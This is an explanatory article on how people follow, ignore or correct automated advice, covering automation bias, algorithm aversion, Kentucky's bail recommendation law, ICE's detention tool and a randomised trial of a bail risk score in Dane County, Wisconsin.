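# How judges and customer service agents work with automated recommendations

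## How people follow, ignore and correct automated advice

Automated decision support is software that estimates, ranks or proposes while a person makes the final decision. A judge in an American court may see a risk score when setting bail, the conditions an arrested person must meet to leave jail before trial, which often include a sum of money. The score is a number or category, computed from records, that ranks defendants by the chance of a later event such as a missed court date or a new arrest. A customer service agent may see a ready-to-send draft reply beside the customer's message. Judges and agents sometimes follow the advice, sometimes change it and sometimes go against it.

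Even a highly accurate score does little to improve decisions if judges disregard it, as the legal scholars Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judging. They separate three questions that are often confused: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what happens to decisions when judges receive its output as advice. Answering one does not answer the others, and they found substantial gaps in the evidence on how judges respond to advice.

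### Four arrangements

A prediction is a machine's estimate of what will happen, for example that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court. A recommendation is an action the system suggests, for example "release without money bail". Someone has to decide which recommendation follows from a prediction, and the same 20% could support release in one county and detention in another. Albright (2025) uses this distinction in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* to order four arrangements from least to most reliant on algorithms. The examples in the table are illustrations.

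| Arrangement | In a bail court | In customer service |
|---|---|---|
| No machine input | The judge reads the file and decides | The agent writes the reply unaided |
| Prediction only | The judge also sees a risk score | The agent also sees an estimate, say of the chance that the customer will cancel |
| Prediction with recommendation | The judge sees the score and a suggested action | The agent sees a proposed reply |
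| Machine decides | A rule releases everyone below a set score | A chatbot answers the customer directly |

Bail scores can fall in either of the middle rows, depending on what the court prints on the form. The Public Safety Assessment, which more than 40 US counties use, adds up whole-number weights for nine risk factors. The sum is a prediction, but a court that attaches "release without money bail" to low sums has added a recommendation. Suggested replies, such as those that support agents at a software company received in a well-known study, are also recommendations. The agent sees the reply but not the predicted odds that it will solve the customer's problem.

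Courts mostly work in the middle rows, but much of the best-known evidence doesn't cover them. Albright observes that research showing that algorithms outperform judges compares the top row, where humans have full discretion, with the bottom row, where they have none. A recommendation can also affect who is blamed. If a judge follows it and the defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. So a suggested action may change the consequences of a mistake for the judge even when it adds no information about the defendant.

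### Accepting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without enough checking. It can lead to what psychologists call commission and omission errors. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice without looking at other evidence, or despite evidence that contradicts it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka tested how people use automated advice in a simulated cockpit. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short flights on a desktop computer. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on the map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended the response. Skitka told this group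 that the aid could be wrong or silent and that the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid gave correct instructions for 88, wrong instructions for six, and none for the other six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, the students obeyed it an average of 3.92 times out of six. Only one student resisted every time, and 23% obeyed every time. Asked afterwards, the students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was actually 94%, so blind faith in the aid does not explain these errors.

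The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, because the aid was usually right and following it usually helped. A device that carried out every instruction would have scored 88. The students with the aid beat that by less than one event in a hundred, even with lenient scoring that counted any reaction to an unannounced event as a catch.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and found that training did not prevent it. The review also found that complacency, a failure to keep watch over an automated task, appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Judges and customer service agents work under similar conditions, since bail hearings last minutes and an agent may have several chats open.

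### Accepting too little, or unevenly

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the paper's first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They used eight facts about each real past applicant to forecast how the applicant had ranked among classmates, and a statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts. Before the forecasts that counted, some participants practised on 15 applicants and learned how far off they had been, some saw the model's results on 15 applicants, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose, once, whether their own forecasts or the model's would set their bonus, which paid one dollar for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles of the applicant's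 actual rank.

Betting on the model paid $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on human forecasts, but people who had watched the model work were less likely to choose it. They rated their confidence in it at about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among those who had seen no results. Seeing their own forecasts miss did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. Across the five experiments in the paper, participants who saw both records were among the least likely to pick the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. In two experiments on airline passenger numbers, people who had seen the model work were still less likely to choose it, although its errors were about half the size of the humans'.

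Participants in the earlier experiments had to rely on the model entirely or not at all, whereas judges and agents choose case by case, and the difference seems to matter. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Letting professionals override a tool may be part of what gets them to use it at all. In the earlier experiments, participants were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose judgement the algorithm threatens to replace.

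*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites other experiments that found "algorithm appreciation", a preference for the machine's advice. In *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), Zehnle and colleagues pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people and found that consumers' average aversion to AI was about a fifth of a standard deviation, with large differences between contexts. Judges may differ from consumers, but a general dislike that small would be a weak explanation, on its own, for the high override rates that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report from the courts.

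People can also follow advice more readily when it fits what they already believe, for instance about a group. This is called selective adherence. Researchers studying public-sector algorithms tested for it by giving participants forecasts of schoolteachers' performance that other evidence contradicted. The forecasts came from either an algorithm or a human expert, and the researchers found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm. When the researchers then varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants were more inclined to accept a forecast of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This effect did not differ significantly between the algorithm's forecasts and the expert's.

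That is a single experiment, and it is about teachers, but the mechanism it points to would be a problem for a court because average adherence can hide it. A judge who accepts "detain" for one group and often overrides it for another can have the same overall adherence as a colleague who overrides evenly. The first judge's decisions would be unequal even if the score were neutral.

### Why high agreement proves little

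Adherence is the share of recommendations that the professional follows, in whole or in part. It is easy to measure because the computer logs both the advice and the decision, but adherence alone is not evidence of how good the decisions are.

Suppose automated advice is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a person overrides it in 10. If six of those overrides correct wrong advice and four reject right advice, the final decisions are right in 80 + 6 − 4 = 82 cases. If only two correct wrong advice, the final decisions are right in 80 + 2 − 8 = 74 cases. Logged adherence is 90% in both scenarios. A person who overrode 10 cases at random would also get 74 right on average, because a fifth of the advice is wrong.

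The general rule takes three quantities. Let *a* be the accuracy of the advice, *w* the share of wrong advice that the person overrides, and *r* the share of right advice that the person overrides. In yes-or-no cases, where rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one, the pair's accuracy is

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

Overriding helps only if this is larger than *a*, which means (1 − *a*)*w* > *ar*, or

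*w* / *r* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

When the advice is 80% accurate, overriding it improves accuracy only if people reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which they reject right advice. This means more than half of all overrides must be corrections. The successful overrider rejected 30% of the wrong advice (6 of 20) and 5% of the right advice (4 of 80), a ratio of 6. The unsuccessful one rejected 10% of each, a ratio of 1.

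The bar climbs quickly as the advice gets better. It is 1.5 when the advice is right 60% of the time, 9 at 90%, and 19 at 95%. A professional with a fixed knack for spotting bad advice will therefore improve on a mediocre tool and drag down a good one. Skitka's students are a fair illustration. On the events where the aid gave an instruction, they departed from about 35% of the wrong instructions and 6% of the right ones. That is a ratio of about 6, which sounds discerning. But 88 of those 94 instructions were right, so the bar stood near 15, and on these events they would have done better to obey. (Some of their departures were probably slips of attention. The arithmetic is the same.)

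The rule treats all errors as equal, but courts do not. A false positive means acting against someone who would have caused no harm, and a false negative means failing to act against someone who did. If the average correction does *G* good and the average spoiled answer does *L* harm, the condition becomes (1 − *a*)*wG* > *arL*, so people who disagree about *G* and *L* can draw opposite conclusions from the same overrides. The rule also needs adjusting for customer service, where a question has many wrong answers and an agent may replace one with another. If agents who reject a bad suggestion write a good reply only a share *s* of the time, the threshold rises to *a* / ((1 − *a*)*s*). Agents may also reword a good suggestion without making it worse.

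Private information, meaning facts the professional can see and the system cannot, is the most obvious thing that could push a professional's ratio above the bar. In the framework of Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a risk tool predicts from recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge sees those facts too, along with things no database holds, like an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. But the judge also takes in noise, meaning cues that stand out but mean little, and may be tired. Overrides based on real extra knowledge will tend to land on wrong advice, while those based on noise will fall on right and wrong advice alike, leaving the ratio below the bar.

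Pretrial risk tools leave room for correction. Researchers often grade them by the "area under the curve", which is the probability that a tool ranks a randomly chosen person who did reoffend or miss court above a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools that found values from 0.64 to 0.73. But having extra information does not guarantee that people use it well. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* cites a 2026 finding that decision makers with private information weigh AI advice naively.

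### Outcomes that nobody sees

Using the rule requires knowing which advice was wrong, which a bail court often cannot know. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, where outcomes are known only for some decisions. For example, a court can learn whether people are rearrested after a bail decision only if the judge released them.

Court records can't show whether a judge was right to detain defendants whom a tool recommended releasing, because people in jail have no chance to miss court or commit a burglary. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 defendants, and the judge releases 70 and detains 30. Of the 70 released, 14 (20%) miss court or are arrested again. If the judge noticed real danger signs, and 20 of the 30 detained would have missed court or been rearrested, then the judge needlessly jailed 10 people. If the judge was reacting to a scowl, and only six would have,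 the same 20% as among the released, then the judge needlessly jailed 24. The court's records would be the same in both cases.

A judge who releases a defendant against advice may later read about the consequences in the newspaper, but no later event can prove that a detention was a mistake. This gives a cautious judge a reason to favour jail whatever the score. The missing information also makes the tools' accuracy figures harder to interpret, because a test on released defendants covers only people whom some judge already thought fit to release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi complain that validation studies often pay too little attention to how their outcomes came about.

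Researchers cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. They can still measure the effect of giving judges a score by randomising which cases come with one and comparing the groups of defendants, as researchers did in a bail trial in Wisconsin. Customer service has a milder version of the same problem. Researchers can see how each chat ended, but not how the customer would have reacted to a suggested reply that the agent deleted.

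### When the pair beats the better partner

Complementarity means that a person and a system do better together than either does alone. This is a stricter standard than improving on the person's performance, and until 2024 it was hard to say how often anyone had met it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers put the 370 effects from these experiments on a common scale, Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations.

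On the measures those experiments used, people working with an automated system did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Results varied widely around the average. Pairs outperformed both the human and the AI alone when the human was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, which made up about 85% of the effects, showed losses, while tasks that involved producing open-ended content showed a gain of 0.19. That gain was based on only 34 effects and could have been due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. A bail decision is a choice among fixed options, while replying to a customer seems closer to producing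 open-ended content.

One experiment in the collection illustrates this pattern by changing the task while keeping the design, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy constant. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is consistent with the override rule, which sets a threshold of 2.7 for a yes-or-no question when the advice is 73% accurate. Participants who could barely tell real hotel reviews from fake ones did not reach it.

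Most of these experiments took place on the researchers' own platforms, not in workplaces, and almost all predate today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) built a set of AI agents that search for new studies, read them and update the analysis on a schedule. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none in the earlier collection. Human-AI pairs again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effects because few researchers had tested the AI by itself.

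In the newer analysis, pairs did better on both comparisons when person and machine handled different parts of the task. The 2024 collection had only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell whether this helped. Gains over humans alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, which had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. These are correlations across very different experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues present them as ideas to test. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, since people checked only 30 at each stage. The newer analysis left out simple predictive models, so the 2024 figures remain the closer guide for tools like bail scores.

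A person and a tool working together may do no better than the stronger of the two alone. How much this matters depends on whether the stronger one could be used alone. Where the law requires a judge to decide, the tool cannot replace the judge, so a tool that improves the judge's decisions is worth having even if it would do better alone. A company can choose between an assisted agent and a chatbot. If the agent's edits make the replies worse on average, the company pays the agent's wages and gets worse replies than the chatbot would give alone.

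## Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature changed the bail recommendations judges received without changing the risk estimates behind them. Courts usually adopt estimates and recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell which of them influenced a judge's decision. Albright used the Kentucky change to separate their effects.

### The bail call

Kentucky judges usually set bail by telephone. Within 24 hours of a booking, a pretrial officer employed by the courts interviews the defendant, calls a judge and describes the person and the alleged offence. The judge decides in a few minutes, without the defendant on the line. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so defendants who can't raise the money can't pay a bondsman to post it. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police arrested in Fayette County in 2018 on drug, traffic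 and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before trial.

During the period Albright studied, March 2011 to June 2013, officers scored defendants with a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions called the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a prior felony conviction added one. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Officers told judges the level but not the points.

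On June 8, 2011, a state law, House Bill 463, introduced a recommendation to release defendants at the two lower risk levels without money bail. There was no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed with a recommendation had to give the officer a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" was enough.

Judges had been waiving money bail in only 32% of cases. If they had followed the recommendation every time, they would have waived it in about 90%, the share of cases that scored low or moderate. The decision to set the cut-off at scores below 14 was a matter of policy rather than a finding about risk. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching existing practice would have covered only scores below 4.

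A judge who already knows that a defendant is "moderate risk" learns nothing more about the defendant from the law's recommendation of no money bail for that risk level. If advice affects decisions only by informing judges, bail decisions should not have changed.

### Before and after the law

Albright measured how much more often judges waived money bail in low- and moderate-risk cases after the law, then subtracted any change in high-risk cases over the same months to account for whatever else was happening in Kentucky's courts. The data cover about 131,000 first bail decisions. Albright excluded offences for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because fewer such arrests would have changed the mix of defendants.

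The share of low- and moderate-risk cases without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, while decisions in high-risk cases hardly changed. The share rose at every score from 0 to 13, by 14.8 percentage points from a base of 60% among defendants with a score of 0 and by 10.1 from a base of 18% among those with a score of 13. The comparison has less than three months of data from before the law, because the state had reweighted its checklist that March. That leaves little time to check that the two groups were moving in parallel beforehand.

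Judges still required money bail in roughly half the cases where the law advised against it. The share of decisions that matched the recommendation overstates its influence. About 46% of all decisions matched it, but about 31% of all decisions would have matched even if there had been no recommendation.

### Thirteen points or fourteen

Albright's other design uses only cases near the cut-off. Defendants with 13 and 14 points pose nearly the same risk, but after June 2011 only a score of 13 led to a recommendation of leniency. Judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail for defendants just below the cut-off than for those just above it.

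The recommendation doesn't explain all of that gap, because two other things also change at the line. Below it, the officer says "moderate" instead of "high", and about 40% of defendants have a prior felony conviction, compared with 60% above it. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points. Judges waived money bail in 16% of cases with a score of 14, so the recommendation seems to have made them about 40% more likely to waive it for defendants near the line.

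Before the law, officers and judges could leave the risk level out of the call, and afterwards they had to discuss it. Some judges may therefore have started hearing predictions and recommendations in the same month. To estimate how many, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that boundary changed decisions by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges react the same way whenever they hear the label, they were already using it in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9) before the law.

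Now let *L* be the effect, in percentage points, of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". The law newly exposed the remaining 20% of cases to that effect, so the effect of the recommendation itself is

*R* = 6.2 − 0.20 × *L*

*L* should not be negative, and the old gap of 6.5 points limits it to 6.5 / 0.80, or 8.1. That puts *R* between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase in leniency of 30–40%. (Albright's March 2024 version gave about 50% for these marginal cases.)

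The range is too narrow because it accounts for uncertainty about *L* but not for sampling error. The 80% is also uncertain, since it comes from a difference of two points that is not statistically significant. If judges had used the levels in only 60% of cases, the same arithmetic would put the bottom of the range at 1.9 points.

Simpler and more persuasive evidence comes from the roughly 7% of cases that involved a misdemeanour charge and a score of zero, meaning no earlier convictions, no missed court dates and no pending case. The share of these defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, when the recommendation was introduced. New information about risk can hardly explain the rise, because any judge could tell without a checklist that these people were low risk.

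### Who takes the blame

Albright's explanation is liability, by which she means mostly the damage to a judge's reputation when a lenient decision visibly goes wrong.

A simplified version of her model shows how a recommendation could matter. Let *p* be the judge's own estimate of the chance that a released defendant will miss court or be rearrested. Let *M* be what that visible mistake would cost the judge, and *D* what it costs the judge to set money bail, allowing for the chance that the defendant pays and goes home. The judge waives money bail when

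*p* × *M* < *D*

Suppose that *M* is 100 and *D* is 10, in arbitrary units. The judge waives money bail for anyone whose risk is below 10%. Then the legislature recommends leniency. The judge can now point to the law if a released defendant is arrested again, so *M* drops to, say, 60, and the threshold rises to 10 / 60, or about 17%. A defendant whose risk the judge puts at 12% would have faced money bail in May but goes home without it in July, although the judge's estimate of the risk is the same. The legislature makes no such recommendation for high-risk defendants, so for them *M* stays at 100 and the threshold stays at 10%.

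That is the pattern in the data, and Albright adds some anecdotes. After New York's bail reforms, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man freed on low bail went on to kill, and critics objected partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. So judges may face worse consequences for a mistake if they went against harsh advice, and milder ones if they followed lenient advice.

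Another explanation that fits the same pattern is that the recommendation did change judges' beliefs. "Moderate" is a relative label, so a judge may not know what chance of trouble it stands for, and could take the new law as a sign that moderate risk is lower than it sounds. The misdemeanour cases with no risk factors count against this explanation, since judges had so little left to learn about them.

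Default effects are harder to rule out. The law made leniency the choice that needed no explanation. Giving a reason took seconds, but the whole call took only minutes, and people often choose the option that takes the least effort. A judge might also have followed the recommendation simply because it was in a statute. Either habit would increase leniency at every score the law covered and have no effect on high-risk cases, as liability would. Albright's designs show that something besides prediction influenced judges, but not which of these it was. The paper's current abstract is suitably cautious in describing recommendations as "changing the cost of certain decisions", which covers both the effort of explaining a decision and the fear of bad publicity.

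Elections can help separate the effect of a default from the effect of liability, because a default should work equally well in any month. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of bail judges in competitive partisan elections, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. This suggests that judges respond to the prospect of blame. But the advice was to detain, and an approaching election may make a judge tougher whatever the advice says. Liability probably explains part of what happened in Kentucky, though nobody has shown how much.

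### Less money bail, few extra releases

Albright measures the first bail decision, not whether the defendant left jail. The two can differ a good deal, because some defendants who no longer had to post money would have raised it anyway.

The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. Total releases rose much less. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four points, but would have risen by 37 if judges had followed every recommendation.

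Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, was the first to study the reform, using records of more than a million criminal cases. She found a significant change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in releases, and both effects faded as judges returned to their old habits. Sentencing scores in Virginia also lost influence over time. The liability explanation does not easily account for the fading in Kentucky, since the law still offered judges the same protection. Perhaps judges came to doubt that the law would protect them, or perhaps they paid less attention to it once it was no longer new.

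Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. Supporters of risk tools had hoped that more accurate predictions would let courts jail fewer people without increasing crime. Albright cites an estimate that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could cut the jail population by 42% under that condition. But Kentucky judges were already hearing risk levels before the law, so it did not give them more accurate predictions. In the model, a recommendation that lowers *M* makes a judge more lenient but does not improve *p*. Whether the new decisions were better therefore depends mostly on how one weighs releasing a few more people against a few more missed hearings and arrests.

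Kentucky also tried removing judges from some of these decisions, through a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences without requiring bail. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) found that the programme cut their total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by 0.7 points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Because release was automatic, judges could not return to their old habits in these cases. The comparison with House Bill 463 is loose, though, because these cases were less serious than the full range that judges hear.

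### The same advice in different counties

The average also hides what the American Constitution Society report calls "tremendous variation" in how closely judges followed the recommendations. In 2019, Albright found that judges overrode the recommendation for moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black, a result that The Intercept covered. In the 2024 version of her later paper, she found that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who heard more cases with Black defendants were less likely to respond to it.

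A made-up example shows how a racial gap can appear even when each judge treats Black and white defendants the same. Two judges each waive money bail for 30% of defendants. One hears 80 Black and 20 white defendants, and the other hears 20 Black and 80 white defendants. After they start receiving a recommendation, the first judge waives money bail for 35% of defendants of each race and the second for 50%. The share of defendants who avoid money bail rises from 30% for both races to 38% for Black defendants and 47% for white defendants.

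So selective adherence by individual judges does not explain most of this, and a court that audited its judges one at a time might find nothing wrong. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have felt less protected by the recommendation, but this is untested. The April 2025 version of the paper omits the racial analysis. Stevenson found no effect of the reform on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for regional differences in trends. The two findings are compatible because Stevenson measured who stayed in jail, while Albright measured who had to post money.

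### Taking release off the menu

If recommending leniency makes officials more lenient, removing that recommendation should make them harsher. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, studied such a case at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose officers decide whether to detain people while their immigration cases proceed. ICE's risk tool could once recommend detention, release on bond, outright release or referral to a supervisor. ICE removed the bond option around February 2015, according to a court declaration published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020). It removed the outright release option on June 5, 2017.

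Hausman compared decisions just before and just after that date. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. After the date, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, and officers overrode it only slightly more often than before. When officers tried to release someone against its recommendation, supervisors were more likely than before to overrule them.

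The drop is striking, but it is weaker evidence than Kentucky's about what a recommendation does by itself. ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores on the same day, so officers received a different prediction along with different advice, and Hausman says he cannot measure how much each mattered. The new version also referred cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, leaving fewer cases in which the tool gave no answer. ICE officers, unlike judges, answer to the managers who changed the software, so they may have taken the change as an order.

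When the tool could still recommend release, officers rejected that advice well over half the time, but they almost never rejected advice to detain. Either fear of visible mistakes or pressure from superiors would produce this pattern. It continued in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, when 3% of the 339,478 people the tool recommended detaining were released, according to HSToday's report on an inspector general's review.

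## A randomised trial of a bail risk score in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison, ran the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a bail risk score. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the officials who set bail there received the score in a random half of their cases, and researchers led by Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab compared the two halves. In Kentucky, House Bill 463 took effect for every judge on the same day, so Albright had to estimate its effect by comparing months and risk levels.

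### From nine factors to a recommendation

The philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures paid to develop the assessment, which doesn't require an interview with the defendant or use race or gender. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the pretrial reform project APPR, lists its nine factors: the defendant's age, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge is pending, earlier misdemeanour convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, court dates missed in the past two years, court dates missed before then, and any earlier sentence to incarceration.

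These factors feed three separate sums, one for the risk of missing court, one for the risk of a new arrest and one for the risk of a new violent arrest. Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old for shoplifting. She already has a charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date from last year. The weights in NACDL's *PSA Scoring Grids*, which the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers published, give her these points:

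| Factor | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 23 | – | 2 | – |
| Charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One recent missed court date | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total | 4 | 7 | 2 |

The tool converts the first two totals into scores from 1 (lowest risk) to 6, and the third into a yes-or-no "violence flag". A local formula called the Decision Making Framework then combines these predictions with the county's policies, state law and available resources to produce a recommendation. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each county writes its own framework, so this defendant could get different recommendations in different counties.

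In Dane County, the main choice is between a signature bond and cash bail. A defendant with a signature bond leaves jail without paying but may owe a set sum after missing court, though the county rarely collects it. A defendant with cash bail must deposit the money before release, and Wisconsin, like Kentucky, has no commercial bondsmen to lend it.

### Odd and even case numbers

A court officer called a commissioner holds the first hearings on weekday afternoons, in a courtroom attached to the jail. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), an interim report on the trial, describes sessions of 20 to 40 defendants, with three to seven minutes for each defendant. A prosecutor and a public defender speak, and the commissioner has the charges and a police affidavit on a screen.

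If the case number was even, the commissioner and both lawyers also received a printout with the scores, the facts behind them and the recommendation. If it was odd, the software blocked the printout. The clerk usually read the number aloud at the start of each hearing, so anyone in the room could notice a missing printout. Nobody the researchers spoke to could think of a way to rig the numbering.

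One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the vast majority of the cases. He told the researchers that he looked first at the score for missing court and the missed dates behind it, then at whether another case was pending, then at the score for new arrests. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he thought too crude, and not much more to the recommendation, because he doubted it was based on evidence. The trial therefore tested the effect of a page of organised information at least as much as the effect of a recommendation. The predictions and the recommendation arrived together on one sheet, unlike in Kentucky, where judges already had the predictions when the law added advice.

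Hanson called the assessment "the best tool I have" and believed it improved his decisions. When Greiner asked him in December 2019, before there were any results, Hanson said he would be "astonished" if the printout had no effect on missed court dates, new arrests or time in jail.

### Counting errors without seeing them all

A printout can change decisions without improving them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) sorted cases by the decision and by what the defendant would do if released on a signature bond, to find out whether the printout reduced mistakes.

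| | Signature bond | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out of trouble on a signature bond | Correct | False positive (needless cash bail) |
| Would be rearrested on a signature bond | False negative (missed rearrest) | Correct |

Court records show which defendants released on a signature bond later committed misconduct, but not which of those given cash bail would have done so if released on a signature bond. Because of this gap, known as the selective labels problem, the commissioner's total number of errors can't be known. The researchers instead estimate only the difference in errors between the two halves of the trial.

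Suppose each half contains 1,000 cases. Without the printout, the commissioner grants 700 signature bonds, and 160 of those defendants commit new offences while 540 do not. With the printout, he grants 680, and 150 commit new offences while 530 do not, so missed rearrests fall by 10. Because the case numbers split defendants at random, both halves should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If 10 fewer of them received one, 10 more must have received cash bail needlessly. The commissioner therefore makes 10 fewer errors of one kind with the printout and 10 more of the other. The researchers can work this out without knowing how many needless cash bails there were in either half.

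Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is. If a needless cash bail is λ times as bad as a missed rearrest, then

change in harm = change in missed rearrests − λ × change in correct signature bonds

In the example this is −10 + 10λ. The printout is beneficial if λ is below 1 and harmful if λ is above 1. It has no net benefit or harm if λ is 1, which means the two errors are equally bad.

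### The same number of signature bonds

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to 1,891 first-arrest cases from the early part of the trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), the preprint of their paper, gives the counts.

| Recommendation | Decision | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
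| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |

Just over 30% of decisions went against the recommendation when the printout containing it was withheld, compared with 24.5% when it was shown. Showing the printout therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. As in Kentucky, adherence overstates influence, because about 75% of decisions matched the advice when it was shown, but about 70% would have matched it anyway.

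By coincidence, defendants in each group received 705 signature bonds, in about three-quarters of cases. The printout seems to have changed who had to post money but not how many people did. The interim report, which also counts repeat arrests, shows the same pattern. The printout raised the share of signature bonds from 79% to 87% at a new-arrest score of 3 and lowered it from 41% to 25% at a score of 6.

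The commissioners' overrides were mostly lenient. When they could see the recommendation, they granted a signature bond in 48% of the cases where it was for cash bail, but required cash bail in only 11% of the cases where it was for a signature bond. Immigration officers at ICE, by contrast, rejected advice to release far more often than advice to detain. Fear of blame may still have influenced the Dane County commissioners somewhat, since they departed from a recommendation of cash bail less often when they could see it (48% of the time) than when they could not (57%).

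The reshuffling did not measurably reduce errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in missed rearrests, needless cash bails or the two combined, either overall or for men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants. They also analysed cases separately by recommendation and found no sign that commissioners reliably chose the right recommendations to override.

### The score without the commissioner

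The score never set bail by itself, so the researchers had to work out how well it would have done alone. Replacing the commissioner with the score would change only the decisions on which they disagree, and these disagreements come in two kinds.

In 195 of the cases without a printout, the score recommended cash bail but the commissioner granted a signature bond. The researchers know how those cases turned out. Suppose, for illustration, that 55 of the 195 defendants were rearrested. Following the score would have avoided those 55 errors but added 140 needless cash bails, a net increase of 85 errors.

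In another 89 cases, the score recommended a signature bond and the commissioner required cash. Nobody knows whether those defendants would have been rearrested on a signature bond. If all of them would have been, following the score would have added 89 more errors, for a total of 174 more than the commissioner made. If none would have been, it would have removed 89 errors, for a total of four fewer than the commissioner made. The data alone can only place the difference between those two figures, although outcomes from the other half of the trial can narrow the range a little.

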